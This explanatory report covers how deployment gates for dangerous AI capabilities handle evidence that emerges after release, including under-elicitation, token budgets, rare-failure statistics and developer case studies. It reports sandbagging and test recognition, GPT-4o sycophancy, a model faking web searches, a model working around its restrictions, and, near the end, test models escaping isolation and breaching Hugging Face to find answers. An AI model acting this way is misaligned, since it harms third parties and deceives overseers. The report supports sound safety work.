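# How deployment gates for dangerous AI capabilities should handle evidence that arrives late

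## What is a deployment gate, and how can evidence arrive late?

A deployment gate is a point at which an AI developer or regulator decides whether to allow a model's wider use, refuse it, or allow it with conditions. The decision depends on whether the model has a dangerous capability and whether the precautions around that capability are good enough. A dangerous capability is one that could contribute to severe harm, for example by giving substantial help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Many AI companies now commit to such gates. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares twelve company policies, nine of which contain conditions for halting a deployment.

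The people making a gate decision have only the evidence available at the time. More evidence emerges later, as people use the model, find better ways to test it, connect it to new tools or train it further. Late evidence is evidence that bears on a gate decision but becomes available only after the decision is made.

### The steps of a gate

Before a model is finished, its developer defines capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous capability that require stronger safeguards. According to Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company sets its thresholds by identifying the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm, then working out the smallest set of capabilities the model would need to do so. A model reaches one of the thresholds in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical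 threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI's definition of severe harm includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses.

Next the developer tests the model. According to *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, the quickest method is to compare the model's scores on standard question sets with those of an older model already judged safe. This takes days. Bottleneck tests look for one skill that experts believe stands between an attacker and serious harm, such as laboratory technique, and can take a couple of weeks. Threat simulations are the most realistic tests. Novices carry out a harmless stand-in for part of an attack, some with the model's help and some without, and the testers compare how often each group succeeds. All of these results depend on elicitation, which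 is the effort to draw out the most a model can do through prompts, tools, computing time or training.

Comparing test results with the threshold takes judgment, because the threshold describes help with a real attack, while the test measures performance on a smaller, safer task. Developers therefore keep a safety margin between measured capability and the threshold to allow for what tests miss and what comes later. Google sets "alert thresholds" a little below its real ones, so that a warning comes before a model can cross a real threshold between rounds of testing. At OpenAI, a low score can help rule out a capability. A high score does not prove that the capability is there, so it leads to further checks, such as attempts by human experts to get dangerous help from the model. When OpenAI has been unable to rule out that a model had crossed a threshold, it has sometimes treated the model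 as having crossed it.

If the model has reached the threshold, the developer adds safeguards to lower the risk from the capability. These include training the model to refuse certain requests, monitoring its use, and checking who the users are. Staff then attack the safeguards to test them and estimate the risk that remains. For its more serious thresholds, Google also asks for a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use.

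Somebody then has to decide whether to deploy the model. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews one report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, then recommends for or against deployment. Under the company's *Preparedness Framework*, its leaders can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees them. The leaders may also choose a limited release, such as one with fewer users or with some functions switched off. After release, far more people use the model, and for far more kinds of task, than in any test.

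### Several gates for one model

A model may pass through five gates: further training, use by the developer's own staff, limited access for outsiders, general release, and release of the weights.

The gate on further training is the newest. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework already requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches the "Critical" level, whatever the plans for its release. OpenAI first put a model at that level in *Path to Astra*, also in September 2026. It had concluded that Astra, with the right tools and access, could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected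 systems without a person guiding each step.

Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos Preview shows the middle of the sequence. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company held a 24-hour review in February before letting staff use the model widely. In April it gave a small number of partners access for defensive cybersecurity only and decided against general release. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that by June the company considered new guardrails strong enough to offer a model called Fable 5 to the public, while it kept Mythos 5 for vetted users.

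Releasing open weights means publishing a model's parameters so that anyone can run, copy and retrain it. This step should have its own gate, even if the model is already on general release. A developer that runs a model as an online service can carry out a rollback by withdrawing the model or a feature, or by returning users to an earlier version. It cannot recall weights that others have copied, and Google warns that anyone who has the weights may also be able to remove the safeguards.

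When a developer has several gates, evidence can arrive too late for one but in time for a later one. For example, staff might notice in their daily work that a model is much better at breaking into computers than its tests suggested. That is too late for the decision to let staff use the model, but in time for the decision on public release. A developer that releases a model straight from the laboratory to the public can't learn from staff use first.

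### Four kinds of late evidence

Late evidence that a model is more dangerous than the gatekeepers believed can have four causes, which call for different precautions. The examples here are invented.

Sometimes the model already had the capability, but the tests did not draw it out. Suppose a developer sets its threshold for hacking at 20 solved tasks out of 40. In March, its testers give the model a plain instruction for each task, and it solves nine, so the developer releases it. In July, a university team tries the same tasks with a better prompt, which has the model write a plan first and check each step, and it solves 26. The model has not changed, and the testers could have used the same prompt in March.

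To account for this kind of evidence, gatekeepers should put real effort into elicitation and, as OpenAI does, treat a one-time result as a lower bound on what the model can do. Google also warns that other people may put significantly more effort into drawing out a capability than the developer did. The safety margin should reflect how hard the testers tried, and someone should repeat the tests when methods improve.

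A capability can also appear after the gate. Imagine a model that can provide only textbook virology when its developer tests it. Six months later, a small company fine-tunes it (trains it further, usually at a small fraction of the original cost) on several thousand laboratory records and connects it to software for planning experiments. The combined system can now troubleshoot experiments about as well as a specialist. More computing time can have a similar effect without any retraining, if users let the model work on a problem for a day where the testers allowed ten minutes.

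Here the testers may have made no mistake. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a model may fail a bottleneck test with today's tools and pass the same test with tools that appear later. This case can be hard to distinguish from poor elicitation, but it helps to ask whether a better-funded team could have found the capability on the day of the decision. If not, better testing of the model as it stood would not have helped. The gatekeepers have to consider what others could foreseeably turn the model into, decide who may fine-tune it, and require a new decision when it changes substantially. Google reassesses later versions of its own models if they have meaningful new capabilities that could undermine the original case for accepting the risk. Reassessment is easier for a developer's own updates than for changes that outsiders make to a copy.

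Evidence can also arrive late because a behaviour is so rare that testing is likely to miss it. Suppose that a model working as an office assistant deletes a customer's backups about once in a million sessions to free up disk space. Its developer knows that the model can delete files, but not that it will do this unasked. If the behaviour occurs with probability *p* in each session, and the sessions are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* test sessions is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With 50,000 test sessions, the chance is about 5 percent. For a 95 percent chance, the developer would need roughly 3/*p* sessions, or three million. After release, with five million sessions a day, the behaviour would occur five times a day on average.

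Anthropic describes the same difficulty in its own testing, where many of the worst behaviours are rare, so staff need a large number of transcripts to spot them. More testing helps, but at some point only large-scale use will supply enough transcripts. Gatekeepers can widen access in steps, monitor each step, and have a rollback ready. This works much better for small harms that accumulate than for a single catastrophe. The Frontier Model Forum likewise says that deployments a developer can quickly modify help mainly with risks that grow continuously, rather than with sudden, severe harm.

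Finally, the world around a model may change while the model stays the same. Say a developer finds that its model can help a novice look for security holes in the control systems of small water utilities. A rival's online service gives the same help with fewer safeguards, so the developer reasons that releasing its own model would add little risk, and releases it. (Google lists the capabilities and safeguards of other public models among the factors it may consider.) A year later, the rival tightens its safeguards. The developer's model is now the easiest place to get this help, even though its test results are still accurate.

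Attackers also adapt continually, so Anthropic does not guarantee in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that it will keep meeting its standard for protection against chemical and biological misuse, though it expects to. Developers can prepare for such changes by writing down, when they make a decision, what has to remain true for it to remain right, and by assigning someone to check. OpenAI's written justifications include the foreseeable conditions under which they may no longer hold. Changes can also make a model less dangerous. If utilities repair the security holes it could find, for example, a restriction that was sensible at the gate may no longer be needed.

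### The comparison with drugs

Drug regulators have decades of experience with gates and with evidence that arrives after them. A new drug normally goes through three phases of human trials before approval. In phase I, researchers typically give it to 20 to 100 healthy volunteers or patients to learn which doses people tolerate and how the body processes the drug. In phase II, they test it in up to several hundred patients with the disease, looking for signs that it works, the right dose and common side effects. In phase III, they usually compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in several hundred to about three thousand patients to find out whether its benefits outweigh its harms. The sponsor or the regulator can stop the drug's development between phases.

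Approval permits the manufacturer to sell the drug for stated uses, with a label listing doses and known risks. Research continues after approval because trials tend to leave out people who will later take the drug, such as pregnant women and patients on several other medicines, and because most trials are too short and too small to show every harm. As with the office assistant, a side effect that affects one patient in 10,000 has only about a one in four chance of appearing among 3,000. So regulators and manufacturers collect reports from doctors and patients, search health records and run further studies, known as phase IV, and approved drugs often receive new warnings as a result. The parallel with AI is close for rare harms, and fair for harms that arise because the world changes, since a medicine introduced later may interact badly with an older one. It is weak for capabilities that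 somebody adds after release, because patients cannot alter a drug the way people can retrain a model.

In both fields, people receive late evidence after they have already invested heavily in the product. A sunk cost is money, time or effort that has been spent and cannot be recovered. Escalation of commitment means continuing or increasing investment in a course of action after new evidence counts against it.

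### Two ways for a gate to go wrong

Gatekeepers can pass a dangerous model or block a safe one, and both mistakes do harm. A model that finds security flaws can help attackers break into a hospital's computers, but it can also help the hospital's staff fix the flaws first, so blocking it may leave the hospital worse off.

Late evidence is much more likely to show that a gate wrongly passed a model than that it wrongly blocked one. Once a dangerous model is in use, customers complain, researchers probe it and investigators trace attacks back to it. One well-documented attack may be enough to show that the decision was mistaken. A blocked model produces almost no such evidence, because there is no record of the repairs people would have made with it, and the absence of harm is expected whether or not the model was safe. Some evidence can still come from a rival releasing a similar model without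 harm, or from the developer letting a few outsiders use the blocked one. But the rival may have different safeguards, and a few trusted users reveal little about what a large public would do.

Some mistaken approvals of dangerous models will also go unnoticed, because attackers hide their methods and a copy of a model on a private computer sends its developer no records. Still, any list of a gate's known mistakes will probably include too few of the safe models it blocked. Gatekeepers who learned only from that list would tighten their rules after each incident and seldom find a reason to loosen them.

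## Why do tests before release miss dangerous capabilities?

Tests before release can miss a dangerous capability even if nobody changes the model afterwards. Testers may fail to draw out the model's best performance, a problem known as under-elicitation, and they will probably miss very rare behaviour. More skill and money can reduce under-elicitation considerably, but the number of trials testers can afford limits how rare a behaviour they can rule out.

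### Abilities the testers did not draw out

Chain-of-thought prompting, which became widely known in 2022, is the classic example of a technique that reveals capabilities a model already had. A user asks the model to work through a problem step by step before answering, so it writes down intermediate results and can build on them. Large models solve many more mathematics and reasoning problems this way, with no change to the model itself. A careful tester in 2021 would probably not have tried it, and so would have underestimated the large models of the time.

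In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) estimated such gains by asking how much more computing power a developer would have needed in training to get the same improvement. If a model trained with computing power *C* does as well with a new technique as a model trained with *C′* does without it, the "compute-equivalent gain" is *C′*/*C*. They estimated that chain-of-thought prompting gives a gain of more than 9 on many benchmarks (standard sets of test problems).

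They applied the same measure to tools, changes to the prompt, agent software (programs that let a model plan, keep notes and delegate to copies of itself), methods of choosing among many attempted answers, and fine-tuning on better data. Most of the gains were above 5, and some were above 20. Toolformer, a small model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics, although GPT-3 took about 20 times as much computing power to train. Some techniques greatly increase the computing power needed to run the model. Generating 100 solutions to a mathematics problem and having a second model pick the best gave a gain of more than 26, but multiplied the computing power needed by about 200.

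These estimates are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, and the researchers whose results they used had reason to choose benchmarks on which their techniques did well. The figure for chain-of-thought prompting is probably too high, because the larger model in that comparison had too little training for its size. Another set of models gave much lower estimates. A high figure can also mean that extra training hardly helps on that benchmark. But the finding that changes that take little compute can add a lot to a finished model doesn't depend on any one estimate. Developers now build step-by-step reasoning and tool use into their models, so today's testers start with many of these gains, but they still can't use techniques invented after the tests.

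More recent research has focused on computing time. A model working as an agent runs commands, reads the results, corrects its mistakes and tries again. Testers usually stop it after a fixed number of tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured how much capability tests miss because of this limit. It estimates a model's "time horizon" for hacking, which is the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that the model completes 80 percent of the time. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026), the best models had a time horizon of roughly two hours with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, and roughly 14 hours with a limit of 50 million.

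The limit matters because longer tasks take more tokens. AISI found that an agent needs thousands of tokens for something a person could do in one minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. A fixed limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and those are often the ones a gatekeeper most needs to know about. One of AISI's tests is a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model finished it with a limit below 30 million tokens.

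An attacker doesn't need special skill to get these gains. In an earlier experiment on two simulated networks, AISI found that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59 percent, with no sign of levelling off, and that the person running the model needed no technical sophistication. The main obstacle, for testers as well as attackers, is cost. On difficult tasks, AISI found that each doubling of the budget adds about the same amount to the success rate, so each further improvement costs twice as much as the last. As the price of a token falls, a criminal gang may later be able to afford a budget that only a government could afford when the model was released.

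Some published scores are low by design. In one series of tests, AISI keeps the 2.5-million-token limit because without it, models succeed too often for AISI to calculate their time horizons. The resulting scores are useful for comparing models, but they are a poor basis for deciding whether a model is safe to release.

The gains from computing time vary greatly by subject. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), the technical study behind AISI's July results, tested six models on five benchmarks with much larger computing budgets than usual. The models could also submit answers repeatedly, and software summarised their earlier work when it grew too long. The table shows how much the average score rose from the top of the usual budget range to the largest budget in the study.

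| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

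Computing time can still matter in software engineering, despite the small gains there. Testers already use large budgets for those benchmarks, and AISI reports a rise of about 25 percent between 1 million and 10 million tokens. On HealthBench, by contrast, every model stopped improving within a very small budget. AISI suggests that extra computing time helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program or trying an exploit. If so, a token limit probably hides less capability in laboratory biology, where the model may have to wait days for a person to report an experiment's result.

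Some of these gains also depended on help that a real user might not have. On Humanity's Last Exam, the average gain was 15.5 points when the model received feedback on whether each answer was right, and 8.3 points when it did not. But a hacker usually gets this kind of feedback, because an attempt to break into a computer either works or fails.

Attackers may also get more from a large budget than defenders do. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) compared models on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, and on BOTS v1, which tests defensive security work. Success on Cybench rose with spending, while extra spending on BOTS v1 brought no meaningful improvement. Two benchmarks are too few to settle the matter, but they suggest that a test run on a small budget could understate a model's usefulness for attack more than its usefulness for defence.

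The problem grows with each generation of models. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models usually score higher with large token budgets, solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably. Across models from the past year, AISI estimates that hacking ability rose about 60 percent faster when measured at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A developer that keeps the same token limit from year to year will therefore underestimate its newest models the most.

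### Models that recognise a test

A model can also do badly in a test because it refuses the task, and the Frontier Model Forum advises testers to separate refusal from inability. Sandbagging, in which a model appears to try but deliberately underperforms, is harder to deal with. To sandbag only in tests, a model would need to tell them from ordinary use.

Current models can often tell when they are being tested. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked it which came from tests. It labelled 98.9 to 100 percent of the transcripts from each group of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4 percent of real conversations. The clues were often obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called "solution.py". *EvalDetectBench*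 (2026), a benchmark that measures this ability across current models, cites earlier cases in which models brought up being tested without being asked, such as when Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being in a test of its alignment.

A model can recognise a test without sandbagging in it. Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 explicitly reasoned about being tested for alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend, in 1.2 to 26.8 percent of transcripts from alignment tests. They found no such reasoning in capability tests. Reasoning about the oversight process, a broader measure, appeared more often in every group of tests than in real use. This evidence depends on the model writing its reasoning down, so it can't rule out sandbagging. Still, the evidence that testers use too little computing time is much stronger than the evidence that models hide dangerous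 capabilities from them.

### What a clean test can rule out

Suppose that the testers have drawn out everything the model can do, and they now want to know how often it does something harmful. They run *n* independent trials and see no failures. If the probability of a failure in each trial is *p*, the chance of this clean result is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find how large *p* could be, they look for the value at which a clean result would happen only 5 percent of the time:

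(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *np* ≈ 3, and

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If *n* tests produce no failures, we can be 95 percent confident that the true failure rate is no higher than 3/*n*. This is called the "rule of three". Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons reporting operations with no deaths or complications. They considered it accurate enough for more than 30 cases.

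If 1,000 patients take a drug and none has a certain side effect, the risk could still be as high as 3 in 1,000, which would mean 3,000 cases among a million users. Similarly, if a developer runs 100,000 test conversations without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 100,000, which would mean 30,000 failures in a billion conversations.

These are upper limits, and the most likely number may be much lower. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using such limits in further calculations out of caution can lead to bad decisions. It recommends starting with an estimate based on what people already know about the event, then updating it with the data. Methods that assume no prior knowledge give different answers. After 100,000 conversations without a failure, one standard method, which adds half a failure to the count, predicts about 5,000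 failures in a billion conversations, while another, which adds a whole failure, predicts about 10,000. If the previous model failed once in ten million conversations and the new one is similar, both predictions are probably too high.

The rule of three also holds only if the testers notice every failure. Williams and colleagues used an automated audit to look for new kinds of misbehaviour in a sample of about 700,000 conversations. They assumed it would reliably find a kind of misbehaviour only if at least ten examples appeared, and they allowed for up to ten undiscovered kinds. Under those assumptions, an audit that found nothing new could rule out only kinds that occurred more often than about once in 35,000 conversations. For one particular failure that the audit could recognise from a single example, the rule of three would have given a limit of about 1 in 233,000.

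The rule also assumes that test conversations are a random sample of real ones, which they seldom are. Testers write many of them by hand and cannot foresee every use, so a clean result may be weak evidence about kinds of conversation they never tried. A token limit creates the same problem. If a model never completes an attack in 10,000 attempts at 2.5 million tokens each, the rule puts an upper bound on its success rate at that budget, but not at 50 million tokens.

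Some users also search for failures, whereas patients don't look for the dose and diet most likely to cause a side effect. An attacker will keep rewriting a request until the model complies. Repeating the same request can also work. If a model answers a certain dangerous request one time in 100, someone who sends it 300 times has a 95 percent chance of getting an answer.

Model failures can also spread by copying. A user who finds a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards can post it online, and thousands of people can use it the same day. Rare reactions in patients don't spread this way, since one patient's reaction doesn't make the next patient more likely to have it. Because of copying, uses of a model are not independent trials, and the average failure rate in a test can't predict how many failures will follow.

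### Forecasting rare behaviour

An ordinary test sends each query once, so it can miss dangerous answers that a model gives only rarely. A model asked 10,000 times how to make a poison might refuse 9,999 times and comply once, and a single query would almost certainly record a refusal. Testers can learn more by sending the same query many times and measuring the fraction of answers that show the behaviour. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls this fraction the query's "elicitation probability" and bases a forecasting method on it.

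In a large deployment, most of the risk often comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. The more queries people send, the higher the maximum is likely to be. The method predicts how fast it will rise. The researchers convert each elicitation probability *p* to a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*), which increases with *p*. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that the highest scores should follow a straight line. If one query in *n* has a score above ψ, then

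log(1/*n*) ≈ *a*ψ + *b*

The researchers estimate *a* and *b* from the ten highest scores in the test, then extend the line to the number of queries they expect after release. For the worst query, −log *p* shrinks by a constant factor with each tenfold increase in the number of queries.

In an invented test of 1,000 queries, the tenth-worst query has an elicitation probability *p* of one in a million, and the worst has one in 10,000. Between the worst 1 percent and the worst 0.1 percent, −log₁₀ *p* therefore falls by a third, from 6 to 4. If it falls by another third each time the number of queries grows tenfold, it will be about 2.7 for the worst of 10,000 queries and 1.8 for the worst of 100,000. The worst of 100,000 queries is therefore forecast to produce the harmful answer about once in 60 attempts, although the testers may never have seen that answer.

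To check the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write up to 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from small samples of these queries and checked them against much larger samples. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86 percent of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, 72 percent were. The average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 orders of magnitude), so the forecasts outside that range must have been very far off. The method underestimated the risk 34 percent of the time, while a simpler statistical model used for comparison underestimated it 72 percent of the time.

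This is useful, but it falls well short of forecasting a real release. The largest simulated deployments were at most a thousand times the size of the test, whereas a developer might need to forecast from thousands of queries to billions. In most of the misuse experiments, the researchers measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, because measuring every harmful answer would have taken far more resources. They also drew the test and deployment queries from the same source, so they did not study attackers who adapt. They suggest that developers could keep running the method after release to forecast how much longer the risk will stay low.

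When harmful answers are very rare, it takes many samples to estimate how often a model gives them. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) alter a model's internal activity to make an unsafe version. They collect its answers, then weight each one by how likely the original model is to give it compared with the unsafe one. If a harmful answer is 10,000 times as likely from the unsafe version, it counts as one ten-thousandth of a failure. This gives a better estimate for any particular query from fewer samples, but the developer still has to know which queries to try.

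Williams and colleagues tackle that problem with real conversations that users had with an earlier model. They remove identifying details, delete the last answer and have the new model write another. An automated grader counts misbehaviour in the new answers, and the researchers use its frequency to forecast how often the new model will misbehave after release. Once the model is released, they apply the same grader to real use and compare the results. They did this for OpenAI's GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations.

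The forecasts were usually right about whether a problem would become more or less common. In 13 cases, the rate of some kind of forbidden content changed by at least half between one model and the next. Williams and colleagues predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them, while OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts that have caused trouble before, was right in seven. Most of the predicted rates were within a factor of two to five of the true rate.

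The largest error for GPT-5.4 was much worse. The model sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had done a search. Williams and colleagues predicted this would happen 1.7 times in 100,000 answers, but it happened 35.2 times, or 21 times as often. They attribute most of the error to differences between their simulation and the real service, which better engineering could reduce. For GPT-5.4 as a whole, their forecasts were no more accurate than assuming that each problem would be as common as it had been with the previous model. The method did better when rates changed substantially, which are the cases that matter most at a gate. The researchers also revised the final GPT-5.4 forecasts after the model was released, though before looking at the results, so the forecasts were not quite a test of prediction before release.

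Replaying real conversations makes the model less likely to detect the test. GPT-5.2 identified replayed conversations as tests about as rarely as it did real ones. Outsiders can also use the method, though somewhat less accurately. Forecasts from a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for those from OpenAI's own recent data.

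But replaying past conversations tests a new model only on what past users asked for. If nobody asked last year's model to plan an attack because it was too weak to help, the replayed conversations will not show what the new model would do if asked. The method is also likely to miss very rare failures. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a sample of one million.

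### How large should the safety margin be?

The safety margin should depend on the kind of error the developer is guarding against. The developer can work out the margin for computing time from the test itself. Suppose the threshold for hacking is 20 solved tasks out of 40, and the model solves 12 tasks at half the largest test budget and 14 at the full budget. If each further doubling adds two more tasks, as AISI's results suggest it might, the model will reach 20 with eight times the full budget. A developer that expects users to use that much computing time during the model's lifetime should treat a score of 14 as reaching the threshold. If the model solves 14 tasks at both budgets, a much smaller margin is enough. McFadyen and colleagues also compare results at the full and half budgets to judge whether a model is still improving.

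A developer that has tested a model only with a small token budget needs a wider safety margin. AISI estimated that the best models could complete two-hour hacking tasks with 2.5 million tokens and 14-hour tasks with 50 million. If the threshold for stronger safeguards is the ability to complete 14-hour tasks, a model tested with 2.5 million tokens should trigger those safeguards at about two hours. This sevenfold difference comes from one set of hacking tasks and will probably grow, because newer models gain more from extra tokens.

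Tests should also allow for better prompts and tools, so Davidson and colleagues recommend a safety margin. They cite Anthropic's 2023 policy, under which a model passed a task if it succeeded only 10 percent of the time and reached the threshold if it passed half the tasks. Their estimates suggest that a developer should ask whether a model trained with five to 20 times as much computing power would cross the threshold, and if so, treat the present model as close to it. A multiple near five seems reasonable for a model that skilled testers have studied with the best current techniques, and one near 20 for a model they tested in a hurry. Davidson and colleagues suspect that the techniques yield less when combined, so multiplying all the possible gains together would probably make the margin too large.

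For minor harms that add up over many conversations, the errors in OpenAI's forecasts suggest a safety margin of about a factor of 20. Suppose a developer could accept false web searches in 20 of every 100,000 answers. Without a margin, it would have approved GPT-5.4 on the forecast of 1.7, and the true rate, 35.2, would have exceeded its limit. A margin of 20 would have required a forecast of 1 or less, so the developer would have investigated before approving the model.

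No margin of this kind is enough when a single failure could cause a catastrophe. To be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below one in a billion, a developer would need three billion trials without a failure, all representative of real use and correctly graded. The developer has to rely instead on safeguards that still work when the model fails, and on limits on who can use the model.

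Wide margins also block models that would have been safe. Developers can often narrow them by testing more thoroughly. A developer that tests with a budget of 50 million tokens has already measured most of what the sevenfold allowance is meant to cover, so it can reserve its margin for larger budgets and techniques not yet invented.

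## What have AI developers done when evidence arrived after a gate?

Since 2025, AI developers have repeatedly had to act on evidence that their tests had missed. They usually acted within a day or two of accepting that something was wrong, but accepting it sometimes took much longer. In the most serious case, OpenAI's staff investigated a warning 23 days before they stopped the tests responsible.

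### An update withdrawn within days

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered people and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had done well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, though they did not name sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy, so the testers' unease was its only reason to hold the update back. It released the update anyway, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

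The trial with users was a poor check on the model's tendency to agree with people. OpenAI had begun training the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it thinks contributed to that tendency. It then used the same kind of rating to judge the model in the trial, where a model that had learned to please its raters would probably do well.

OpenAI began releasing the GPT‑4o update on a Thursday and finished on Friday. By Sunday, user feedback and its own monitoring had convinced the company that the model was not behaving as intended. Staff changed the system prompt that night to reduce the damage, and on Monday they began moving users back to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so a large user base does not in itself prevent a quick rollback. This rollback was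 easier because a very similar older version was ready and nobody had had time to become dependent on the new one.

Sycophancy is a behavioural fault, much less serious than the dangerous capabilities that most gates are meant to catch. But the case shows that some "late" evidence is available before the decision, in a form that gatekeepers discount. OpenAI has since said that it will block a launch over bad behaviour based on testers' impressions alone, even if the numbers look good.

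### Stronger safeguards before the tests were conclusive

A month later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with AI Safety Level 3 safeguards without having established whether the model needed them. Anthropic requires these safeguards for models that reach a capability threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

Anthropic could do this because it had begun preparing the safeguards early. According to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), it started when its previous model did not yet need them, because it expected that a later one might. The safeguards included automated filters that check requests and answers in real time, and more than 100 security controls against theft of the model's weights. They required some extra computing power and occasionally blocked harmless questions.

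Anthropic said it would keep testing the model and might remove or adjust the safeguards if the model was below the threshold. If later tests showed that the model had reached the threshold, the safeguards would already be in place and nobody would have to withdraw anything. In a discussion of the forum post *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, one reader wondered how a model that has reached the threshold differs from one that Anthropic treats as if it had. Both have the same safeguards on the day of release, but they differ in what it takes to remove them. A developer that calls its safeguards provisional should therefore say in advance what test result would justify removing them.

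### A model withdrawn from staff

In 2026, OpenAI let a limited number of staff use an unreleased model designed to work alone for very long periods, the same model that had disproved the unit distance conjecture in geometry. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the model sometimes worked around its restrictions to finish tasks. OpenAI's tests had not detected this behavior, and the company paused access.

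The developer then built new tests from the failures staff had seen, trained the model to retain its instructions during long sessions, and gave users a better view of what the model was doing. It also added a monitor that follows a whole session, because a series of individually harmless steps can add up to something the user would not have approved. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user.

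Before restoring access, OpenAI recreated a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved and ran the model in them again with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. It restored limited access, and several weeks later it reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

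OpenAI sees this as limited deployment working as intended. No set of tests can cover everything, so a developer should start with a few closely monitored users, pause when something goes wrong, and fix it before giving more people access. The case supports this view because the failures were discovered while the model was still inside the company.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI on the blog thezvi, praised OpenAI for taking the model offline and publishing a candid account, but objected to how it brought the model back. The replay showed that the safeguards caught more of the model's attempts to get around its restrictions, but not that the model had lost the inclination to try. He argues that a developer that learns from small failures has to fix their cause, because more capable models will find ways past its patches. If it only patches each problem as it appears, it is "sitting on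 a time bomb". OpenAI accepts part of this argument, warning that failures its tests miss may have greater consequences as models take on longer and more complex tasks.

The replay also provides little evidence about new kinds of failure, because it used situations in which the model was already known to misbehave.

### The warnings before the Hugging Face breach

A day after publishing that account, OpenAI disclosed a much more serious failure. Its models had escaped from an isolated environment during a test of their hacking ability and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the test's answers.

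The model mainly responsible was a research prototype that had not passed any release gate, and OpenAI (2026) said it had never intended to release it. OpenAI had decided that it could safely test the model with its usual safeguards switched off, so that the results would show the model's full ability. The safeguards it had developed for staff use of long-running models did not apply in these tests, and OpenAI was not monitoring the model's reasoning. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reports that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said it had underestimated what the model could do.

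OpenAI later published a technical report with a timeline of the decisions. On 27 June, a security tool detected unusual activity. The staff on call traced it to the hacking test but advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July, after a second alert, staff found that the models had taken control of an internal service and shut it down. They closed the gaps they had found and let the tests resume on 7 July. The next day, the models found another way out, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face.

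Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July, connected it with the breach on 20 July, and stopped the tests. OpenAI took about a day to respond to the final alert, but the harm had occurred a week earlier.

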